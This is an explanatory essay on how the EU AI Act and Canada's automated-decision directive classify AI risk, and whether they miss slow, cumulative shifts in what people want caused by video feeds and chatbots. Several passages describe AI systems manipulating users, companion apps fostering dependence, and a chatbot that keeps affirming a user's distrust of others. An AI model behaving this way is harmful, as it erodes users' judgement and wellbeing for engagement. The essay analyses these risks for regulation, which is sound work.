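# Classifying AI risk when harm comes from slow changes in what people want

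## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers

AI risk classification sorts artificial intelligence systems into risk tiers by the harm they could do, so that lawmakers can set stricter duties for the more dangerous ones. The best-known scheme is in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and Canada's federal government has had a different one since 2019. Both classify systems mainly by per-decision stakes, meaning the harm that one output or decision could do on its own. This suits a system that turns down mortgage applications, but is less obviously suited to a video feed or a chatbot, which may make thousands of small choices for the same person and, over months, change what that person wants.

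### Risk, and why duties attach to tiers

Engineers and insurers commonly treat risk as severity times probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing €100 both come to €10, so they count as equally risky. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk more loosely, as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. The looser definition makes sense because the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and there is no agreed monetary value for discrimination or lost privacy. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act has no numeric thresholds for such harms, so developers, standards bodies and regulators have to work out what is acceptable.

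Neither version specifies the unit of exposure. An assessor can compute risk for a single decision, for one person's year of use or for a whole population, and a system that looks harmless in a single decision may not look harmless over a year or across a population. The definition also omits time. A negotiating draft from the European Parliament, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, would have defined "significant risk" partly by the "duration of its effects", but the final Article 3 does not define that term.

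With risk tiers, a company can look up its class before it sells anything, and inspectors can spend their time on a limited set of systems. Estimating the risk of every product and setting duties to match would overwhelm the regulator and leave makers unsure of their obligations. Teichmann traces the EU's tiers to two legal principles. Precaution supports banning a practice that could do grave harm, even while the science is unsettled. Proportionality forbids burdens heavier than the aim requires, which is why most AI systems face hardly any. For systems between these two extremes, makers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and some risk will remain.

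### The four categories of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) distinguishes four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk. The first covers practices that the EU AI Act bans, including social scoring and some forms of manipulation.

High-risk systems may be sold only if their providers (the Act's term for the makers) manage and document the risks, control the quality of the data, allow for human oversight and make the system robust against errors and attacks. The transparency category carries much lighter duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems fall into the minimal category, which includes most AI on the market, from spam filters to video games.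 The Act imposes no duties on these systems but encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the high-risk rules for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, now apply only from 2 December 2027. In December 2026, a company can already work out that its system belongs on that list, but it does not yet have to meet the duties that follow.

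### How a system becomes high-risk

There are two routes into the high-risk tier, both in the European Commission's text of *Article 6*. One runs through product safety law. An AI system that is a product such as a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the product needs a safety assessment by a third party. The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas:

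- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Under Annex III, a system is high-risk only if it is meant for one of the particular uses listed within these areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive. The Commission can add a use by itself, but only within the eight areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. The European Commission explains that, when judging this risk, it must consider the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it and how much harm it has done or could do, among other things. Adding a ninth area would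 require new legislation.

A system's place on the list depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the general part of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as fit for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses, so excluding them only in the fine print does not help much. Putting a human in the loop does not change the classification either, because the intended purpose stays the same. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

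Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system does one of four jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of completed human work, detecting departures from past decision patterns without replacing the human's assessment, or preparing for a later assessment. In the European Commission's example, software that sorts university applications by level of study would be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants or marks their documents as more or less useful would not. Providers make this judgement themselves, but they must document it before the system goes on sale and register the system.

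The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a listed system that does this is always high-risk, however small its part in the final decision. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, interests or reliability. Predicting how people will behave counts as profiling, but sorting them by age or height does not necessarily count.

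Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would also treat several AI components as one system where they jointly influence "an individual decision", so that a company cannot escape the tier by splitting its software into parts that look harmless. The rule does not group together many decisions about one person.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's scheme covers software that makes administrative decisions for federal departments or helps officials make them. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for these departments, issued the scheme's Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Before using such software, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. The department's answers are scored, and the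 total places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Typical effect of the decision | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Up to 25% |
| II | Probably reversible, short-term | 26–50% |
| III | Hard to reverse, ongoing | 51–75% |
| IV | Irreversible, permanent | 76–100% |

A department's raw impact score drops by 15% if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points. From Level II, the department needs a review by outside experts or peers, and at Levels III and IV a human must also make the final decision.

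The EU assigns AI systems to risk tiers according to their intended use, while Canada gives much more weight to how a system affects people and whether those effects can be reversed.

### A loan scorer and a video feed

Some banks use software to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. It may make one decision about a person in several years, but someone who is refused can lose a home. Annex III lists this use, evaluating creditworthiness, under essential services. Judging a person's finances and reliability counts as profiling, so the software cannot qualify for the exemption and is high-risk.

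The boundaries of that entry follow the stakes of the decision quite closely. In the European Commission's draft, the entry covers ordinary consumer credit and mortgages but excludes special loans for leisure or travel because they are not essential. It also excludes software whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment.

A video feed is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually based on records of past behaviour. No entry in Annex III covers the selection of entertainment. The nearest entry covers systems that influence elections or voting, but the European Commission says a system must aim at electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". General recommenders that show political content among other things therefore stay out of the high-risk tier, even though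 they may sway opinions.

That leaves the two lower categories, and official guidance wavers between them. The German regulator, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, puts recommendation algorithms in the tier with transparency duties, yet the same page has personalised product suggestions among the applications that present no particular risks. The duties themselves concern things like chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. A feed that only ranks videos made by people does none of this, so the minimal category seems the better reading. (Large platforms have separate duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.)

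Profiling does not change a video feed's risk tier, even though the feed profiles its viewers all day, because the profiling rule only removes an exemption from systems already on the Annex III list. Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, observes that a credit scorer and a music recommender both profile people, one to judge creditworthiness and the other to judge taste. Nannini worries that the rule will treat helpful personalisation in sensitive areas as severely as harmful manipulation. That is a fair worry about, say, a system that recommends job candidates, but it does not apply to the music recommender or the video feed, which are not on the list.

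The Canadian directive binds only federal departments, so a private bank's loan scorer and the commercial feed have no level under it. If a department used the same loan software to decide on student loans, a refusal might delay a degree by a year, and the system would probably be rated Level II or III, depending on how easily applicants could appeal or try again. A single recommendation from the feed, if assessed anyway, would be rated Level I, because its effect ends when the viewer swipes to the next video. The criteria include how long an effect lasts and whether it can be undone, which are the properties that matter for slow change. But the assessor applies them to a decision, and a shift in taste over a year need not be the effect of any one decision.

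How the loan scorer compares with the video feed depends heavily on whether risk is measured per decision or per year. Suppose, using invented figures, that the loan scorer has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant, at a cost of €4,000, and that each video the feed chooses carries an expected harm of a fifth of a cent. The loan scorer's risk per decision is then €200, which is 100,000 times the feed's. But the feed makes 36,500 choices a year, with a total expected harm of €73, so the loan scorer's single decision is less than three times as risky as a year of the feed. This total assumes that the small harms simply add up. Each might instead fade before the next one arrives, or they might reinforce each other, and we can't tell which from arithmetic alone.

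### Preference, belief and choice

Saying that a feed changes what someone wants requires distinguishing preferences from beliefs and choices, which people mix up in everyday talk. A preference is a person's ranking of options by how much they want them. A belief is something they think is true about the options. A choice is what they actually do, which depends on their preferences and beliefs, as well as on habit, tiredness and what is available.

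Suppose Ana would rather watch a documentary about whales than a clip of someone falling off a skateboard. Her feed shows her both, and she plays the clip because she wrongly believes she has already seen the documentary, so her choice doesn't match her preference. If a friend tells her that the documentary is new and she switches to it, her belief has changed but her preference has not. Now suppose that after half a year of skateboard clips, she picks the clip even when she knows exactly what both videos contain, and is glad she did. Her preference may well have shifted, but the feed's log can't show this because it records only that she played the clip, as it did the first time.

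## Whether present tiers miss harms that build up slowly

If Ana's feed did change her taste, no single clip was responsible. Critics of risk tiers worry about cases like this, and their worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Risk tiers classify a system by the harm that a single use or decision could do.
2. Some systems change people's preferences through many small exposures.
3. Some of these changes are harmful.
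4. No other rule catches them.

Anyone who accepts all four claims must conclude that a system can do serious harm while almost no legal duties apply to it. Reading the law is enough to test the claims about tiers and about other rules. Testing whether feeds and chatbots shift preferences requires experiments, and whether a shift harms someone depends on how to judge a change that also alters the person's own standards.

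### Three kinds of accumulation

The most familiar kind of slow harm builds up in one person. Ana watches thousands of clips, each changes her slightly, and any harm is to her. A researcher could look for it by comparing the change in Ana with the baseline shift, the change the same half-year would have brought without the feed.

Harm can also add up across many people, even if the system influences each of them only once. Suppose 10% of a feed's 45 million users would buy something on credit that they can't afford, and the feed raises that share to 11%. That puts 450,000 more people in debt, but 4.5 million would have got into debt anyway. Since nobody can tell the two groups apart, none of the 4.95 million can prove that the feed harmed them.

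Feedback connects these two processes. The recommender uses Ana's viewing record to predict that people who like whales will also watch skateboard accidents, so it shows accidents to other whale lovers. Video makers notice and film more accidents, and Ana has fewer documentaries to choose from when she next opens the app. According to *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), this loop can close almost in real time for recommender systems. It takes much longer for language models, because it runs through the training of later models.

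An experiment on individual users can miss feedback completely. If researchers switch off personalisation for half the users and compare the two groups, both groups still choose from the videos that creators have learned to make.

### What the tiers count

The claim that tiers look only at single uses or decisions is roughly true of Canada's impact levels, which rate the effects of a decision. It needs qualifying for the EU's high-risk tier, because Annex III lists uses, and some uses go on for years. For example, the European Commission said in its May 2026 review that the list already covers the surveillance of employees on their work platforms.

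Before listing a system, the Commission also weighs how widely people are likely to use it, so it can multiply a small harm by a large number of users. A provider classifying its own system only checks whether the use is on the list and, if so, whether the exemption applies. Neither the Commission nor the provider adds up repeated exposures over a year.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how their systems perform after sale, but it places no such duty on providers of minimal-risk systems. If a feed does harm that shows up only in months of data, the Act leaves it in the minimal-risk category, where nobody has to collect that data.

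### What Article 5 bans

The top tier works differently. Article 5 bans certain practices, and the two that matter here apply in any sector. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, covers a case only if it meets four conditions at once:

- Someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the ability to make an informed decision and so lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
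- The result is significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission said these conditions should be read narrowly, since a breach can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most feeds will probably escape the ban because they do not meet its condition about techniques. The guidelines do not require that a human intended the manipulation. A system can meet the condition if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human testers rated it higher for using them. But incidental manipulation does not count if the provider took suitable precautions, and the guidelines treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and respects the user's preferences and controls. Showing someone another skateboard clip because they finished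 the last one is probably not a manipulative technique, however often the feed does it.

The ban takes more account of harm that builds up over time than the high-risk list does. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, includes harms that may be "accumulated over time". That phrase appears in the passage on exploiting vulnerable people, and recitals only help to interpret a law, so on its own it would do little to extend the general ban on manipulation to slow harms. The 2025 guidelines go further, noting that psychological harm may build up without being obvious at first. They list the cumulative effect of repeated actions among the factors that make harm significant, along with its duration and reversibility. Even brief, reversible effects may matter if they occur frequently.

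The guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make its users dependent on it, which could eventually contribute to suicidal behaviour. Such an app could break the law over months of conversation, even if no single message did. So the premise that regulators look only at single uses or decisions is false for the banned tier.

The guidelines leave less room for adding up harms across many people. The number of people affected can make harm more serious, but the effect on individuals must still be material and significant, so trivial harms would not be enough even if they affected a million people.

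Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also depends on distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not on a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so it gives children much stronger protection against gradual influence. For example, the guidelines treat a game that analyses how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use as banned if it seriously harms the children.

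Lonely adults have less protection because the guidelines exclude loneliness from Article 5(1)(b), on the grounds that anyone can experience it. That leaves only the test for manipulation, which is harder to meet. The guidelines also list examples of systems that are unlikely to do significant harm. These include an AI companion that is humanlike and engaging but does not otherwise manipulate its users or foster unhealthy dependence, and a music service that infers its listeners' moods and picks songs to match, as long as it avoids too many depressing ones.

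### A law about behaviour

Both bans depend on distorted behaviour. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argue that this leaves preferences unprotected. They point out that a system could distort what someone wants without immediately affecting what the person does. The harmful behaviour might follow much later, when the connection is easy to miss. They were commenting on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the final law still refers to behaviour.

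Franklin and colleagues also argue that learning a user's preferences and changing them are parts of one process. Once a recommender has learned what a user prefers, it changes what it shows, which influences what the user does, which in turn influences what the user prefers. They propose that the Act should also ban AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

The 2025 guidelines resolve part of the objection about timing, since they count harm that is reasonably likely even if it comes later, and they give addiction-like behaviour as an example. The requirement that a system impair someone's ability to make an informed decision is a harder problem. Suppose a feed slowly gives a man a taste for gambling. By the time he opens a betting account, he knows the odds and what he could lose, and he wants to bet anyway. The feed has led him to a decision he would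 not otherwise have taken, and it may cost him his savings. Yet it is hard to say that the feed impaired his ability to make an informed decision, because he is well informed. The Act therefore covers a system that gives people false beliefs more easily than one that changes what they want.

The guidelines do offer a way around this. Under them, an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. If the gambler did not know that the feed had been cultivating his taste, he lacked that understanding. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument, and he would still have to show that the feed used a prohibited technique.

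The proposed ban on distorting preferences would not solve the problem either. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a liking or disliking. By this definition, schools and advertisements change preferences all the time, so the ban's scope would depend on what counts as distortion. The ban would also cover only purposeful distortion, so it might not apply to a feed that shifts tastes as a side effect of keeping people watching, which is the case that most needs a rule.

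### Harm without an event or a victim

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the problem of accumulation in 2021, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission's first draft banned subliminal techniques only if someone used them to distort behaviour and physical or psychological harm was likely. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold, which makes it difficult to prove. They also noted that the draft overlooked distortion that arises from how a system and its users affect one another.

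Lawmakers partly addressed the first objection. The final ban covers effects as well as aims and includes financial harm, and Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time. They did less about interactions among users. Under the same recital, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from external factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A platform might argue that its users' behaviour is such a factor, although it would struggle to call the results unforeseeable if it designed the ranking.

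Some harms also have no individual victim. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, another legal scholar, distinguished harm to a person, harm to a group, and harm to an interest of society as a whole, such as democracy or the rule of law. Someone who has suffered no personal loss usually cannot sue, even if the damage to society is large. Smuha drew remedies from environmental law, including public impact assessments, independent monitoring and a right to go to court without proof of individual harm.

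Building on this work, Kommerskollegium argues that EU rules are designed for identifiable harm to individuals and therefore miss the combined effect of many lawful design choices on millions of people over years. "A single recommendation is not harmful", it observes, but a million that all push in the same direction may be. It also attributes the gap partly to how oversight is divided. Market surveillance authorities deal with products and platform regulators with services, while no authority has a clear mandate for long-term effects on society.

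The agency compares AI with chemicals. Early EU laws dealt with particular substances and hazards, and lawmakers later added a broader framework, REACH, because people are exposed to many chemicals repeatedly and at the same time. REACH is a good precedent for regulating total exposure. But toxicologists can measure the dose of a chemical and often know which doses are dangerous, and nobody has equivalent measures or thresholds for videos.

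The evidence Kommerskollegium cites is also weaker on accumulation than on influence in general. The agency relies partly on two large Facebook experiments. Bond and colleagues (2012) tested a message on a single election day, and Kramer and colleagues (2014) altered people's feeds for a week. The experiments provide evidence that a small exposure can affect many people slightly, but they were too short to show whether the effects build up in one person over years. The agency acknowledges that researchers still dispute the size of phenomena such as filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what matches their existing views.

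It is less convincing on chatbots. It assumes that language models give all users broadly similar answers, so the danger is that they make disputed knowledge look settled. That assumption doesn't fit an assistant that remembers earlier conversations and adapts to them.

### The entry that Parliament wanted

Lawmakers considered putting some feeds in the high-risk tier. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add an entry to Annex III, under justice and democratic processes, for systems that recommend user-made content on very large social media platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Parliament reasoned that platforms of this size can strongly influence public opinion, elections and online safety. Negotiators dropped the entry before the Act became law.

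The entry would have been unusual because it depended on the size of the platform and not on any decision about a person. In that sense, Parliament had found a way to classify harm that builds up across many people. But the entry would have done little about how deeply any one person changed. A small app that transformed the tastes of its 100,000 users would have stayed outside the tier, as would streaming services, online shops and chatbots, because they do not recommend users' content on a very large social platform.

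### The Commission's reply

The European Commission must review the bans and the list of high-risk uses every year. Its first review, in May 2026, dealt with several of these concerns. The Commission had received 547 responses to a public consultation the previous summer. About a fifth of respondents suggested changes to the high-risk list, and slightly more than a tenth wanted further bans. Addictive design and companion chatbots came up repeatedly.

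The Commission considers that Article 5 already covers the most harmful kinds of addictive design, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act may cover others. It also says that the worst companion and mental-support chatbots may fall under Article 5's bans, and that those that recognise emotions may be high-risk. A chatbot that meets the definition of a medical device must also comply with medical device rules.

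The Commission concedes that most other self-help chatbots do not fit any use in Annex III. For these, it points partly to the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, which it thinks may reduce some of the risks. That seems a weak safeguard against growing dependence, since people who use a companion app usually know it is a machine and can become attached to it anyway. The Commission promises to monitor addictive design and these chatbots, and to collect more evidence.

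Before it adds a use to the high-risk list, the European Commission wants "a demonstrable and comparable risk", judged against the uses already listed. New technology or public concern is not enough. This is a reasonable safeguard against listing every product that makes people uneasy, but the review does not specify the period or number of exposures over which to compare risks. As in the example of the loan scorer and the video feed, comparing risk per decision can give a very different result from comparing it per year, so the same feed could meet the test on one measure but not the other.

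That comparison would not apply to an ordinary entertainment feed, because the feed belongs to none of the eight areas. Adding a new area was outside the scope of the review, and the Commission does not have to examine the areas themselves until August 2028.

The Commission and its critics are partly talking about different cases. The Commission claims that the law covers the worst addictive design, such as a game that seriously harms children. The critics are mostly concerned with mild influence that no one would call abusive on a given day. The Commission could therefore be right about the worst cases and still not have answered its critics.

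### What 3,791 incident reports could show

The European Commission also looked for evidence in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mainly news media. Between January 2024 and May 2025 it recorded 3,791 incidents. Commission staff sorted them into six categories and set aside those that involved only hypothetical risks. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or were already covered by other EU laws. Staff looked more closely at around 30%, or some 1,100 reports, because they might involve a banned practice or one of the high-risk areas.

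This method can find some important gaps. The reports drew attention to AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, which Article 5 did not ban. Each image is a distinct event with an identifiable victim, so journalists can report on it.

Gradual harm rarely produces a single incident for a journalist to report. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the chatbot may keep confirming the user's interpretation until the user finds it hard to consider another. The researchers offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. If it did happen, no single answer would look like an incident.

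Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for cases where safety assessments underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see, and all three apply to the OECD's database. First, there may be no striking event. Second, even if someone notices a change, they may not know what caused it. A person who becomes more isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Third, measuring such a change requires choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline, and a short news summary can't provide these.

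The database could still include a slow process that ends dramatically, such as a suicide after months of conversations with a companion app, because the death would probably make the news. But it would not include someone who lost interest in friends or study over the same months, or the users who benefited. Even with many reports, researchers could not tell how often the app does harm without a count of all users and a comparison with similar non-users.

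Finding no reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance a feed slowly harms its users. The database will contain no valid report of such harm if the feed is harmless, and will still contain none 98% of the time if it is harmful, because the harm is so hard to notice. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing should lower the regulator's estimate only from 30% to 29.6%.

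The European Commission admits that the database is incomplete, that the reports are unverified and that their descriptions are often too brief to classify. It did not rely on the reports alone, but in its discussion of AI for independent learning, it cited the lack of identified incidents, along with limited evidence of high risk, as a reason not to extend the list. That argument works for sudden failures, but it does little to show whether years with an AI tutor change how much a pupil wants to work things out alone.

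None of this shows that gradual harm is common. Li and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they accept that repeated use can also help people, for instance by making them less lonely. They also accept that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They therefore ask for more evidence on a persistent personal adviser than on a tool for one limited task. This would focus research on the systems most likely to change their users, without treating every long conversation as dangerous.

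### The other rules

The remaining premise is that no other rule catches these harms. Several EU laws cover parts of the territory, as this table sets out.

| Law | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulation or exploitation likely to do significant harm | Influence on most adults without a manipulative technique |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Unfair practices that distort consumers' economic decisions | Shifts in taste that no unfair practice caused |
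| General Product Safety Regulation | Risks to physical and mental health from consumer products | In practice, slow effects that are hard to attribute |
| Political advertising regulation | Transparency and targeting of political advertisements | Everything that is not political advertising |
| Digital Services Act | Among other things, systemic risks from very large platforms | For those risk duties, smaller services |

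How much these laws achieve depends on enforcement, which has barely begun for the AI Act. The rules for enforcing its bans took effect on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans themselves. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend the existing bans. The amendments also banned generating non-consensual sexual deepfakes, effective 2 December 2026, but added no comparable ban on gradual influence.

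The high-risk tier is further behind. Its duties for AI in regulated products start only in August 2028, eight months after those for Annex III. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The Commission missed that date and published its draft on 19 May. Final guidelines could clarify the existing entries, but they can't add a new one for entertainment feeds.

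Other rules therefore catch some slow harms, contrary to the premise. A child hooked by a game's reward schedule has a claim to protection under Article 5, and an adult whom a companion app has manipulated into dependence may have one too. The gambler who slowly acquired his taste for betting has less protection. If the feed only showed him more of what he watched, and he was a healthy adult who knew the odds when he bet, he falls outside the high-risk tier and probably outside the bans. He might benefit indirectly from a very large platform's duty to assess systemic risks, but on a smaller platform he would have to rely mainly on general consumer law and show that the feed was unfair to him.

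## How economists model tastes that change with experience

Some economists would deny that tastes changed even in the case of the gambler whose feed drew him into betting. They would look instead for a change in what he knows, what he can do or what things cost him. Others think that markets, jobs and repeated exposure form people's tastes. They treat preferences as endogenous, meaning that preferences come partly from the experiences people use them to judge. Economists on both sides often treat experience as a stock that builds up with use and fades without it, which lets them calculate how far many small exposures could move someone.

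### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued for fixed tastes, which "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They took the Latin proverb to mean that there is therefore nothing to argue about, whereas people usually quote it to mean that arguing about tastes is pointless.

Stigler and Becker start from the idea that people want things like the enjoyment of music or social distinction, rather than goods for their own sake. People use goods, time and skill to produce these things. Part of the skill comes from earlier consumption, and Stigler and Becker call this stock of experience "consumption capital".

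In an invented example, Clara finds opera tedious until a friend with a spare season ticket starts bringing her along. An evening normally costs €60 and at first gives her one unit of enjoyment. By the end of the season she can follow the plots and tell a good soprano from a dull one, so the same evening gives her three units. The price of a unit has fallen from €60 to €20, and she starts buying her own tickets, as people tend to when something gets cheaper. Her desire for musical enjoyment relative to everything else she wants has not changed.

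In Stigler and Becker's example of harmful addiction, heroin users want euphoria, and each dose reduces their capacity to feel it later. The same euphoria then takes more heroin, so users feel less euphoria even though they may take more heroin to make up for part of the loss. "Harmful" refers only to this shrinking capacity and does not imply that the users are making a mistake.

Stigler and Becker treated advertising in a similar way. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that modern advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker replied that an advertisement changes what people believe a product will do for them, rightly or wrongly, and that this is enough to explain why they buy more. By the same reasoning, a feed that makes betting look glamorous would change a viewer's beliefs about betting but not his tastes.

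This approach is attractive because it rules out explanations like "her tastes changed", which can account for any behaviour after the fact. Economists can instead predict and check the effects of prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis can't be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. But consumption capital can also be made to fit any behaviour, because nobody can observe it directly. An economist who infers it from Clara's ticket purchases can't then use it to explain those purchases.

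### Preferences that markets and jobs shape

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that economic institutions shape preferences themselves. Bowles defines preferences broadly, as the reasons for what people do other than their beliefs and abilities, so they include values, habits and addictions. The article describes five ways in which markets and other institutions might affect them:

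- They frame choices. People may feel entitled to a public service, but if a company sells them the same service, they compare its price with other things they could buy.
- They reward people in ways that affect their sense of competence and of acting by their own choice.
- They influence who deals with whom and for how long, and therefore whether it pays to have a reputation for honesty.
- They set the tasks people do all day, which can affect their values and personality.
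- They change how children learn values, for example by moving part of their upbringing from the family to schools.

Some of the article's best evidence comes from Robert Karasek's study of Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both. Karasek found this pattern in eight of the nine groups he examined. Because employers had changed the jobs, the pattern is harder to explain by passive people choosing passive work.

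Experiments also provide some support. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that two features of markets, anonymity and competition, both reduced people's concern for others. But a laboratory session is short, and people may behave selfishly in a market game without becoming more selfish elsewhere. Bowles conceded that few of the five effects had evidence that would convince a determined sceptic.

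### Can evidence separate the two accounts?

Clara's ticket purchases fit both accounts. Stigler and Becker would say that she has become better at enjoying opera, while Bowles could say that she has come to want it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a more general formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer can't infer both someone's preferences and how rational they are from their behaviour without further assumptions about what is good for them.

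Bowles proposes a test for whether an institution has changed people's preferences or only their incentives. If only their incentives changed, their behaviour should go back to normal when they leave the institution. If their preferences changed, the new behaviour should also appear in settings that have nothing to do with the institution. The Swedish workers' behaviour fits the second case because the design of a job does not directly reward or punish what someone does on a day off.

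Clara would pass part of it too, since she keeps going to the opera after the free tickets run out. But Stigler and Becker would also expect this, because her skill outlasts the tickets. A better experiment would separate skill from exposure. One group of newcomers could take a course on plots and voices but hear very little opera, while another heard a lot of it in the background without explanation. If only the course led people to buy tickets, that would favour consumption capital. If background listening worked just as well, that would favour a change in taste, although Stigler and Becker could still reply that listening trains the ear.

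This dispute matters less for classifying AI systems than for deciding whether Clara is better off. Her ranking has shifted on either account, because she used to rank the cinema above the opera and now ranks the opera higher. If her tastes are fixed, the same standard applies before and after, but if they have changed, someone has to decide whether her earlier or her later preferences should count.

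### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) extended the idea of consumption capital to people who plan ahead. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on what they consume now and on a stock of past consumption. The stock grows with each cigarette, drink or hour of television, and decays at a constant rate. People are potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later.

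The addiction is rational because people take this into account. For a smoker, the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the cost of its effects on future health, earnings and craving. Smokers weigh this full price against the pleasure and follow a consistent plan, although they may care much more about the present than the future. If they foresee everything and still smoke, preventing them would make them worse off. On this view, users' addiction to a feed would not in itself justify putting the feed in a stricter risk tier.

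One testable prediction of the theory is that smokers who learn that cigarettes will cost more next year should smoke less now, because a weaker habit will be cheaper to maintain. Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was down by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which would be surprising if smokers ignored the future. The drop shows that many smokers respond to news about their health, but someone who struggles to follow their own plans might respond to it too.

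People who pay to restrict themselves are harder to explain. Someone with a consistent plan to use their phone for an hour a day has no reason to pay for a lock, since they can put the phone down. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for this behaviour among about 2,000 American adults in 2020. All of the participants installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a random 60% set daily time limits that were hard to override.

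Limits were optional for this group, but 78% still had limits in the final weeks that were strict enough to restrict their original use. Having the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people in the group would give up $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks.

The researchers also tested whether people plan ahead. They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their phone use during a three-week period, and told them three weeks in advance. A rational addict would start cutting down immediately to make the paid weeks easier, but the participants' early response was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully take their habits into account. Yet they predicted quite accurately that using their phones less during the paid weeks would lead them to use them less afterwards, so they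 apparently understood the habit but ignored it when deciding what to do.

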